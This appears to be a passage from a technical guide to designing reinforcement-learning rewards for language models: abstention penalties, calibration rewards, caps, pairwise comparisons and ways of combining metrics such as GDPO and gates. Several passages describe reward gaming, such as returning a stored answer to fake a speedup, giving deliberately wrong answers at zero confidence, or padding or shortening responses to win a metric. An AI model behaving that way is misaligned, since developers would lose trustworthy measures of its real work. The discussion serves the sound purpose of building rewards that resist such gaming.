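Reweighted partial credit accounts for about 5.8 points of VeRPO's 8.8-point gain over standard GRPO. VeRPO also favors solutions that need fewer attempts and omits the division by the standard deviation, and a version with these changes but no partial credit reached 34.7%. The gain was much smaller when the model had only one attempt at each problem, averaging 1.3 points across six benchmarks.

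These experiments support pass-or-fail scoring as the default for code when the model sometimes succeeds. When it never succeeds, partial credit is useful as a warm-up. A developer who wants to keep partial credit throughout should reweight the tests and reward full passes separately. All three studies used models of four to eight billion parameters and programs with automatic tests, so they are weaker evidence about larger models or about essays, where "fully correct" may have no clear meaning.

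### Wrong answers and unanswered questions

Pass-or-fail scoring also gives every kind of failure the same score. On factual questions, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a confident falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep making things up. A guess has some chance of being right and loses no points if it is wrong, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

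Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model answers only those 60 questions, leaves the rest blank and scores 60. The other guesses on the remaining 40 and, on average, scores 70 and gives 30 false answers, so right-or-wrong grading ranks it higher.

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost λ. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being correct, the expected score for answering is

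$$q - (1-q)\lambda$$

This is above 0 only if *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the developer sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with 80% confidence then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and one with 70% confidence has 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The guessing model's total drops from 70 to −20, while the honest model keeps its 60. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

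A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. Adding λ to all three scores and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a correct answer, *t* for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. GRPO computes the same advantages from both sets of scores.

### What happens when models train on these penalties

In GRPO, the effect of a penalty for wrong answers depends on which responses appear together in a group. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a group of two, in which one response abstains and the other is wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both 0, so the model isn't encouraged to abstain. With a penalty of 1, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer scores −1, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. In groups that contain a correct answer, both scoring schemes discourage abstaining. Right-or-wrong scoring can therefore only reduce abstention, which quickly fell to nearly zero in the experiments.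 With the penalty, the model continued to abstain on some questions.

Penalising wrong answers can also make a model abstain too much. Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong that it could later learn to answer. With a penalty of 1 and a 10% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of −0.8, while abstaining scores 0, so the model learns to abstain. Once it abstains in every response, all its scores are the same and learning stops. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and attributes it to the many early groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The threshold formula describes the best behaviour for a model with fixed knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that a model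 in training will learn what it could before it starts to abstain.

Models also respond differently to the same reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. IBM's Granite-3.3-2B almost never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. With the same 0.3 reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that training had little to reinforce.

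At the far end of the scale, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. The formula then gives a threshold of 1, and a model optimized only for this reward could abstain on every question. The training also penalized drift from the original model, which discouraged the model from giving up correct answers. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

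*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty also produces only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered. A medical service and a quiz app would need separately trained models. Kalai and colleagues suggest putting the threshold in the prompt instead, which could let a single model learn to answer cautiously or freely as instructed. The threshold therefore belongs in the harness's record with the prompt, because the same answer can deserve different scores under different instructions.

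### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another way to avoid a fixed threshold is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a correct answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

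The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer with the same confidence scores −0.64, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 scores −0.01.

It is easy to check that honesty pays. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

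This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The relative weight of the correctness and Brier terms affects what the model learns. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0. If the Brier term counts double, the best expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right is 2*p*² − *p*. This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model would again do better with a deliberately wrong answer and zero confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* concludes that correctness should have more weight than calibration. Even with equal weights, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more than a deliberately wrong one.

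The logarithmic score, another standard measure for forecasts, fails for a related reason. Its penalty for confident errors has no limit, and with natural logarithms a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from HotpotQA that require information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

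| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Adding the calibration term barely reduced accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors the new reward, because the other models weren't trained to state their confidence. A stricter comparison pairs a model with a second one trained to predict whether the first is right. The pair's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, close to the new reward's results, but this approach requires running two models. The model trained with the new reward still had a large calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, above 0.2, and it sometimes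 gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The main practical advantage over a penalty is that developers can choose the threshold after training. One product can show only answers with a stated confidence above 0.9, another can show all answers above 0.5, and both can use the same model.

### Capped and compressed scores

Some metrics have no natural maximum. Suppose the reward is how much faster a program runs than the original version, and four programs are 1, 2, 4 and 100 times as fast. The developer can use these numbers directly, take their logarithm, or cap them at 4:

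| Speed relative to original | Advantage, raw | Advantage, logarithm | Advantage, capped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.95 | −1.35 |
| 2 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −0.54 | −0.16 | +0.96 |
| 100 | +1.73 | +1.66 | +0.96 |

On the raw scale, one extreme result gives the other three programs nearly the same negative advantage, even though one is four times as fast and another shows no improvement. The logarithm separates these three because it treats every doubling of speed as an equal gain. The cap stops rewarding additional speed once a program is fast enough.

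An extreme score is also suspect. A program that is 100 times as fast may contain a brilliant idea, or it may skip the calculation and return a stored answer. A cap limits the reward for such a trick, although here the trick would still earn as much as a real fourfold speedup. Similarly, if the difference between a judge's grades of 0.9 and 1.0 mostly reflects a preference for longer explanations, a cap at 0.9 removes the incentive to write them.

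Compression also changes how much risk a model learns to take. One method might always make programs four times as fast, while another makes them nine times as fast half the time and otherwise doesn't improve them. The risky method has the higher average speedup, 5 against 4. On a logarithmic scale the steady method scores higher, because it always gives two doublings and the risky one averages about 1.6. A developer who wants rare breakthroughs should therefore be careful with compression.

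A cap can also create groups with no learning signal, because all advantages are zero when every response reaches the cap. That is the right result if performance at the cap is good enough, but a cap set too low will end learning early. The harness should also record the uncapped result so that the developer can see differences above the cap and move it if necessary.

### Scores from comparisons

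A judge may find it hard to say whether an explanation deserves 0.7 or 0.8 but easy to say which of two explanations is clearer. A harness can use such comparisons by letting every response in a group compete with every other and rewarding each with its share of wins. For the explanations in the running example, C beats the other three, A beats two, B beats one and D beats none:

| Answer | Explanation quality | Advantage, quality grade | Share of wins | Advantage, share of wins |
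|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.0 | +1.09 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| A | 0.9 | +0.78 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.47 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The comparisons preserve the order of the explanations but not how far apart they are in quality. A is almost as good as C, yet the gap between their advantages is now as large as the gap between A and B. This protects training from a judge whose scores drift, but it also magnifies trivial differences. Four excellent explanations would get the same spread of advantages as four of very unequal quality, so the model might learn whatever length or style wins the comparisons. Allowing ties reduces this effect.

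Comparisons within a group also cannot show whether the model is improving. One response's win is another's loss, so the average share of wins is always one half, however good the responses become. To measure progress, the harness must also compare some responses with a fixed set of reference answers.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. Four responses form 6 pairs, 16 form 120 and 64 form 2,016, and a judge that favors whichever answer it reads first has to see each pair in both orders. One way to avoid this cost is to train a reward model on a collection of comparisons and let it score responses individually. In the usual version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the probability that one response beats the other:

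$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning against each other, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Only differences between scores have meaning on this scale, so a developer should not use a score such as 3 as an absolute threshold without first scoring some known answers. GRPO can use these scores unchanged.

### Success in any of several tries

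The scores so far each describe one response, but some metrics describe a set of responses. One is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. It suits cases where a reliable checker can pick out the successful try, such as a program with good tests or a proof that software can verify. If users see only one answer, a high pass@k is of little use to them.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A small increase in *p* raises this by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For the chance that all *k* tries succeed, which is $p^k$, the corresponding factor is $kp^{k-1}$. With three tries, the factors are:

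| Chance of success per try | Single try | Any of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.01 | 2.71 |

Training a model to succeed in at least one of three tries concentrates on tasks it rarely solves, while training it to succeed in all three concentrates on making nearly reliable behaviour fully reliable. With pass-or-fail scores, both goals change how much each prompt counts, but not which response to a given prompt is better.

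To train on such a metric, the harness has to divide a group's result among its responses. Li and colleagues give the standard estimate for a group of *n* responses of which *c* pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The second term is the chance that *k* responses drawn from the group all fail. Two of the four answers in the running example pass every test, so the estimate for two tries is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Giving all four answers this same reward would provide no signal, so the harness can form every pair, score a pair 1 if it contains a passing answer and 0 otherwise, and reward each answer with the average score of its pairs. A and D, which pass, then get 1, while B and C get 2/3 because two of their three partners pass.

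The gap between passing and failing answers is now 1/3. If only one of the four answers passed, the gap would be 2/3, and if three passed it would be 0, because every pair would contain a passing answer. The larger gap on harder tasks is intended, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes most of this effect, because rewards of 1 and 2/3 then produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. To keep the effect, the developer has to leave out the division or apply the extra weight to each prompt after dividing.

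Even with the right weights, this metric scores every pair 0 if no response in the group passes. The model then learns nothing from that group, just as it would under pass-or-fail scoring.

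## How can several metrics be combined into one reward?

The harness reports three metrics for each of the four customer-records answers, but GRPO needs one number per answer. Most developers start with a weighted sum. Suppose working code matters most, so the share of tests passed gets a weight of 0.6, and the security check and the explanation get 0.2 each. Answer A then scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78.

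| Answer | Tests passed | No security flaw | Explanation quality | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.78 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | −1.51 |
| D | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | +1.31 |

D ranks first, which is reasonable for a developer who prioritizes working code. But training would still make A slightly more likely, even though its program passes unchecked user input into a database query.

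### Compensation

A weighted sum allows *compensation*, which means that gains on one metric can make up for a failure on another. With these weights, a security flaw lowers the reward by 0.2, as much as failing a third of the tests. A loses 0.2 to B on security but gains 0.12 from its tests and 0.08 from its explanation, which makes up the whole difference. Developers often want compensation, for example when a program passes one more test but has a slightly duller explanation. But few would accept a security hole in a customer database because the explanation was good.

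The obvious remedy is to raise the security weight. If the other two weights stay the same, A's advantage turns negative once the security weight exceeds about 0.21, but that threshold depends on the other answers in the group. To guarantee that a flawed answer never outscores a safe one, the security weight must exceed the sum of the other two, because the flawed answer may get the highest possible scores on the other two metrics and the safe one the lowest.

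At a weight of 0.9, A's advantage falls to −1.71, but C's rises from −1.51 to +0.33. C still fails half its tests, and its advantage is positive only because A has lowered the group's mean.

### Minimum, product, gate and order

Other rules directly limit how much a high score on one metric can offset a low score on another. A developer can score each answer by its worst metric, or multiply the metrics together. A gate withholds the reward unless a metric reaches a threshold. In the table below, an answer earns its explanation grade only if it passes every test and has no flaw. An ordered rule ranks answers by security, then breaks ties by tests and any remaining ties by explanation. The table converts this ranking into rewards, from 3 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. Advantages are in brackets.

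| Answer | Weighted sum | Minimum | Product | Gate | Ordered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 (+0.10) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−1.43) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.34) |
| B | 0.78 (+0.10) | 0.5 (+0.94) | 0.4 (+0.65) | 0 (−0.58) | 2 (+0.45) |
| C | 0.70 (−1.51) | 0.5 (+0.94) | 0.5 (+1.17) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (−0.45) |
| D | 0.84 (+1.31) | 0.2 (−0.47) | 0.2 (−0.39) | 0.2 (+1.73) | 3 (+1.34) |

All four alternatives discourage A, but they differ in what they reward most. The minimum ranks B and C joint first, the product ranks C first, the gate leaves only D, and the ordered rule ranks D first.

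If the reward is the minimum of the metrics, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Only the worst metric counts, so D could gain only by improving its explanation. The minimum makes sense only if the scales are comparable. If the judge is strict and rarely grades an explanation above 0.4, the minimum will mostly train the model to write better explanations, regardless of how well its programs work.

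The product prevents strengths from offsetting weaknesses only when a metric is zero. C fails half its tests but still beats B because its explanation scores twice as high. The product also depends on where a scale starts. If the judge graded explanations from 1 to 3 instead of from 0 to 1, the products for B, C and D would be 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4, and B would rank first instead of C. Scales that include negative numbers are worse, because two negative scores multiply to a positive reward.

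An ordered rule makes priorities explicit, but later metrics matter only when earlier ones are tied. A yes-or-no security check produces many ties, but if the first metric were response time in milliseconds, there would be almost no ties and the later metrics would have almost no effect. Developers can avoid this by grouping the first metric's values into broad bands.

### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

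B is the compromise among the safe answers, with better tests than C and a better explanation than D. Some developers would want that balance, but no choice of weights ranks B first.

To see this, leave security aside, since B, C and D all pass it, and give tests a weight of *w* and explanations a weight of 1 − *w*. The scores are:

$$B = 0.5 + 0.3w \qquad C = 1 - 0.5w \qquad D = 0.2 + 0.8w$$

C beats B whenever *w* is below 0.625, and D beats B whenever *w* is above 0.6. The two ranges overlap, so B always loses to at least one of them.

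On a plot with tests on the horizontal axis and explanation quality on the vertical axis, the straight line from C to D passes through (0.8, 0.52), and B lies just below it at (0.8, 0.5). Choosing weights is like choosing the slope of a ruler and sliding it in from the top right until it touches a point. Whatever the slope, the ruler touches C or D before it can reach B. B belongs to the Pareto front, the set of answers that no other answer beats on every metric, but weights cannot find it because the front curves inward there (mathematically, the attainable set is not convex). *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes this argument for language models with any number of metrics, and proposes changing the weights during training instead of fixing them.

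A model could do slightly better than B on average by mixing C and D. If it wrote answers like C 40% of the time and answers like D 60% of the time, its averages would be 0.8 and 0.52. But two in five users would still receive a program that fails half its tests. Training also would not hold the model at that mixture, because C and D tie at only one weight, and at that weight every mixture of them scores the same.

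Some rules can select B. The Chebyshev rule multiplies each metric's shortfall from its ideal value by a weight, then selects the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 0.6 for tests and 0.4 for explanations, the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.20 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.32 for D. A gate can also select B. If an answer earns nothing unless its explanation scores at least 0.4, and otherwise earns the share of tests passed, B scores 0.8, C scores 0.5 and D scores 0.

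In practice, such rules have had mixed success. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tried eleven sets of weights in a simple simulated environment and confirmed that weighted sums struggle to find solutions in the dents. The Chebyshev rule also left large gaps, while an algorithm that keeps track of many trade-offs at once found most of the solutions. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of allocation problems, a smoothed Chebyshev rule handled dents better than weighted sums but had trouble when the front was also broken into separate pieces. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explored smoothed worst-case and product-type rules that could in theory reach trade-offs in the dents, but reported training failures, including estimates too noisy for the algorithm to control. A developer who keeps adjusting weights without getting the desired balance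 should therefore try a different rule, though it may be harder to train on.

### Adding first or normalizing first

A and B have the same weighted sum, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, although only one has a security hole. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apple researchers on training models to describe images, proves in general that if the other answers in the group stay fixed, an answer's advantage depends only on its weighted sum, not on the individual scores that produced it.

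Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a different order of operations. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the sum by the group's mean and standard deviation. GDPO, a method from NVIDIA, normalizes each reward separately and adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the reward of response *i* on metric *k*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of metric *k* within the group. A second step normalizes these totals over the whole training batch, so advantages don't grow as developers add metrics. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

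Their simplest illustration has two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1:

| Rewards earned by the two responses | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|
| None and one | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| None and both | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| One and both | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

(The table leaves out the batch step. Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they use the sample standard deviation.) If one response earns nothing, the other should get a stronger signal for earning both rewards than for earning one. GDPO provides this stronger signal, while GRPO gives the same signal in both cases.

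Normalizing each reward separately does not recover every difference between responses. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All totals are 1, so GRPO provides no signal. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages for the two rewards also cancel when added, because the second reward is the exact reverse of the first. Liu and colleagues count this as a case in which GDPO still provides a signal, but the advantages are non-zero only before they are added.

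Leaving the division by the standard deviation out of GRPO would also give a larger advantage for two rewards than for one. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-use task. The model learned to call the right tools about as well as under ordinary GRPO, but none of its test outputs had the required format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. A plausible explanation is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, groups whose outputs differ only in format produce very small updates.

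### Results for GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. The tool-use experiment rewarded correct calls and correct format. The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The programming experiment rewarded the share of tests passed, code that runs without errors, and short responses if the code was correct. The table shows one model and test set from each:

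| Task | Measure | Adding first (GRPO) | Normalizing first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME), DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Codeforces problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| | Programs with errors | 2.5% | 1.8% |
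| | Responses over the length limit | 16.9% | 13.6% |

The benefit is clearest on the secondary metrics. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks. GDPO kept more responses within the limit in all fifteen comparisons, but was more accurate in only ten. In programming, GDPO raised the test pass rate by one to three points with two rewards and barely changed it with three. The tool-use figures are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than a single comparison.

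The comparison with GRPO also doesn't show that all three models became less accurate on the hardest problems, those from AIME, as training with GDPO made them much more concise. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.8% of the AIME problems before training, slightly more than it did afterward. The two larger models lost more, falling from 55.4% to 53.1% and from 63.7% to 56.9%.

Two other studies support separate normalization. Ye and colleagues trained a model on three rewards for image descriptions: correct statements, coverage of what a reference description mentions, and good language. The model's score on DCScore, a test of correctness and completeness, rose from 43.3 to 52.0 with separate normalization but fell to 38.0 when the rewards were simply added. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a small model trained on two rewards peaked early and then declined if the rewards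 were added first, but held its peak if they were normalized first. The paper attributes the decline to differences in spread, because the reward that varies most within a group dominates a plain sum, whatever the developer intended.

### Why separate normalization does not stop compensation

The running example shows the limits of the method. These are the advantages for the same weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, before the batch step:

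| Answer | Tests passed, weighted | Security, weighted | Explanation, weighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.51 | −0.35 | +0.16 | +0.32 |
| B | −0.07 | +0.12 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| C | −0.95 | +0.12 | +0.22 | −0.62 |
| D | +0.51 | +0.12 | −0.28 | +0.35 |

A and B no longer get the same score, but the method now gives the higher score to the one with the security hole. A's score is also almost as high as D's. The batch step rescales the scores and can shift them all by the same amount, but it cannot change their order.

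The spread of the rewards is again the cause, but here it has the opposite effect. The security check has the largest standard deviation in this group, 0.43, against 0.20 for tests. In the plain sum, that gave security more influence than its weight alone would give it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that influence, so a point on tests now counts more than six times as much as a point on security, although the developer asked for three times. GDPO preserves information about which metrics an answer did well on, but it still adds the results, so a high score on one metric can still make up for a failure on another. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly criticizes GDPO as a form of implicit reward weighting in which conflicting rewards can still interfere with one another.

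Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, measured how much this matters for safety. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to talk to simulated dementia patients, with rewards for advancing the care task, treating the patient with dignity and leaving the patient in a good state. A safety judge flagged conversations in which the model, for example, endorsed or permitted something dangerous. The results on 200 new scenarios were:

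| Training method | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the combined reward | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with a safety veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

GDPO improved on GRPO in both respects, but about one in thirteen conversations still contained violations. The veto removed most of these violations but slightly lowered quality. The full method raised quality above its level before the veto by adding rewards for each turn of the conversation and by using ranks within the group instead of means and standard deviations.

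The veto is applied after normalization and replaces the advantage of any conversation that has a violation with a fixed penalty of −λ. In the running example, gating the weighted sum on security before normalization gives A an advantage of −1.71 and C +0.35, the same side effect as a very large weight. Applying the veto afterwards gives A −λ and leaves C at −1.51. Song and colleagues state that a conversation with a violation always ends up below every safe one in its group. Their method adds five ranked rewards, each between −1 and +1, so a safe but poor conversation can score as low as −5, and their claim is guaranteed only if λ is greater than 5. Methods for enforcing limits, such as Constrained GRPO, adjust the strength of such a penalty during training.

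### Easy metrics can win despite a low weight

Weights also fail when one metric is much easier to improve than another, as when a model can shorten its answers more easily than it can solve harder problems. In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy reward dropped.

They then lowered the weight of the length reward for DeepSeek-R1-7B and kept the weight of correctness at 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed how often the model exceeded the length limit on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. The model clearly started to write longer responses only at a weight of 0.25.

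With GRPO, normalization is part of the reason. If all four responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether the length weight is 1 or 0.25. As with partial credit, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. On problems the model cannot yet solve, lowering the weight therefore doesn't weaken the training toward brevity. In GDPO, a lower weight does weaken the length signal, but such a group has no correctness signal to oppose it.

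The remedy that Liu and colleagues tested is to pay the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold *t*:

$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this rule and equal weights, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 1 and a short correct answer earns 2. The sum now works like an ordered rule, with correctness first and length second. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B changed as follows:

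| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the original model, and it still brought most responses under the limit. With the conditional reward, the weights also began to work as intended, and lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily relaxed the limit. A developer who finds that a weight has no effect should therefore check whether one metric is much easier than the others before trying more extreme weights.

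### Sums and products in experiments

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, deal with length by multiplying. Many earlier methods subtract a length penalty from the task reward, so a model can raise its score by writing less even if the answer is wrong. Their method multiplies the task reward *R* by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer relative to its group:

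$$\text{reward} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \, \ell / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ is the response's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and α sets how strongly length affects the reward. Raising the length factor by 0.1 now raises the reward by 0.1 × *R*, so a wrong answer gains nothing and an excellent one gains the most. In their experiments, adding a length term reduced the task reward at every weight they tried, while multiplying by the length factor did not.

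If *R* can only be 0 or 1, multiplying has the same effect as rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. The product is more useful when a judge grades on a continuous scale with no natural threshold for a gate. In chat training, ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled its response length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The new method reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens.

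Multiplying rewards can also cause a problem once most answers are good. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the longer correct ones can score below the group's mean, so training discourages right answers for being long. Li, Lou and colleagues choose α so that a top-scoring response of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage, and drop groups in which every response gets the top task reward.

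Shu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL-RL*, compared the two rules more directly while training a model to answer questions about images. Three rewards measured whether the model was right to reason at length or answer directly, how sound its reasoning was, and whether its answer was correct. They combined the same three rewards by averaging and by multiplying:

| Benchmark | Average | Product |
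|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 46.1 | 49.4 |
| LogicVista | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| MMMU | 63.8 | 66.1 |

Shu and colleagues attribute the difference to compensation. Averaging still gives a lucky guess on a hard problem credit for its correct answer, while multiplying gives it nothing. The choice between averaging and multiplying mattered more than the choice of weights. The reasoning score is an average of three checks, and giving any one of them half the weight changed the benchmark results by half a point or less. Because the checks are averaged, a response that fails one of them loses a third of its reward under the product instead of all of it.

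The advantage of products is sometimes smaller. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared a sum and a product of two scores for rewarding writing that is both good and varied, normalizing the scores before adding them. The product did better on one benchmark and about as well on two others, and the paper chose it because it needs no weights. Products seem to help most when a model can easily raise one metric without raising the others, as it can with brevity.

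### OpenEnv's building blocks

Developers can build these rules from existing components. OpenEnv is a framework for building training environments, and *Rubrics*, part of its documentation, describes components that developers can nest inside one another. In OpenEnv, "rubric" means any such component, even a program that only counts passed tests.

| Component | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `WeightedSum` | The sum of its parts, with weights that must add up to 1 |
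| `Gate` | 0 if the score is below a threshold, otherwise the score unchanged |
| `Sequential` | 0 as soon as any part scores 0, without running the remaining parts |

In the guide's example, a program must compile and then pass at least half its tests before a weighted sum of tests and style determines its reward. A similar sequence for the customer-records request could check security first, then require at least half the tests to pass, and then apply the weighted sum. A would get 0, and B, C and D would keep their rewards of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84. C only just passes the test gate, so if the developer raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, C's reward would drop to 0 and its advantage would fall from +0.35 to −1.00.

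Stopping early saves money, because the judge doesn't have to grade A's explanation once the security scanner has found the flaw. But OpenEnv stores the latest score of every component so that training code can log it, and if a component is skipped, its stored score may belong to an earlier answer. The harness should record a skipped component's grade as missing. A false zero from a crashed scanner also does more damage here than in a weighted sum, because it prevents the remaining components from running.

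### The cost of a gate

A gate gives little signal until the model can pass it. Suppose one answer in ten passes both the tests and the security check, and the reward is the explanation grade for answers that pass and zero otherwise. In a group of eight, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that no answer passes and the model learns nothing. In another 38% of groups, exactly one answer passes. Its advantage is +2.65 whether its explanation earned 0.2 or 1.0, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference. Explanation quality therefore affects training in only 19% of groups. More gates quickly make this worse. With five independent gates that each let half the answers through, 78% of groups give no signal. This is also a reason to be careful with rubrics that gate several groups of criteria.

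Gates also magnify small grading errors. The judge graded A's explanation three times and returned 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. With a gate at 0.9, the 0.8 grade would remove the answer's whole reward, while in the weighted sum it would lower the reward by 0.02. Exact checks such as tests therefore make better gates than a judge's opinion.

Even with an exact check, the threshold needs testing. Ye and colleagues gave their language reward only if a description was between half and twice as long as the reference. Raising the upper limit to three times the reference length improved DCScore from 52.0 to 54.0, but the model's score in CapArena, which compares descriptions head to head, fell from −19.0 to −62.7. When they also removed the lower limit, the model wrote descriptions about a quarter as long and DCScore dropped to 39.4, below its value before training.

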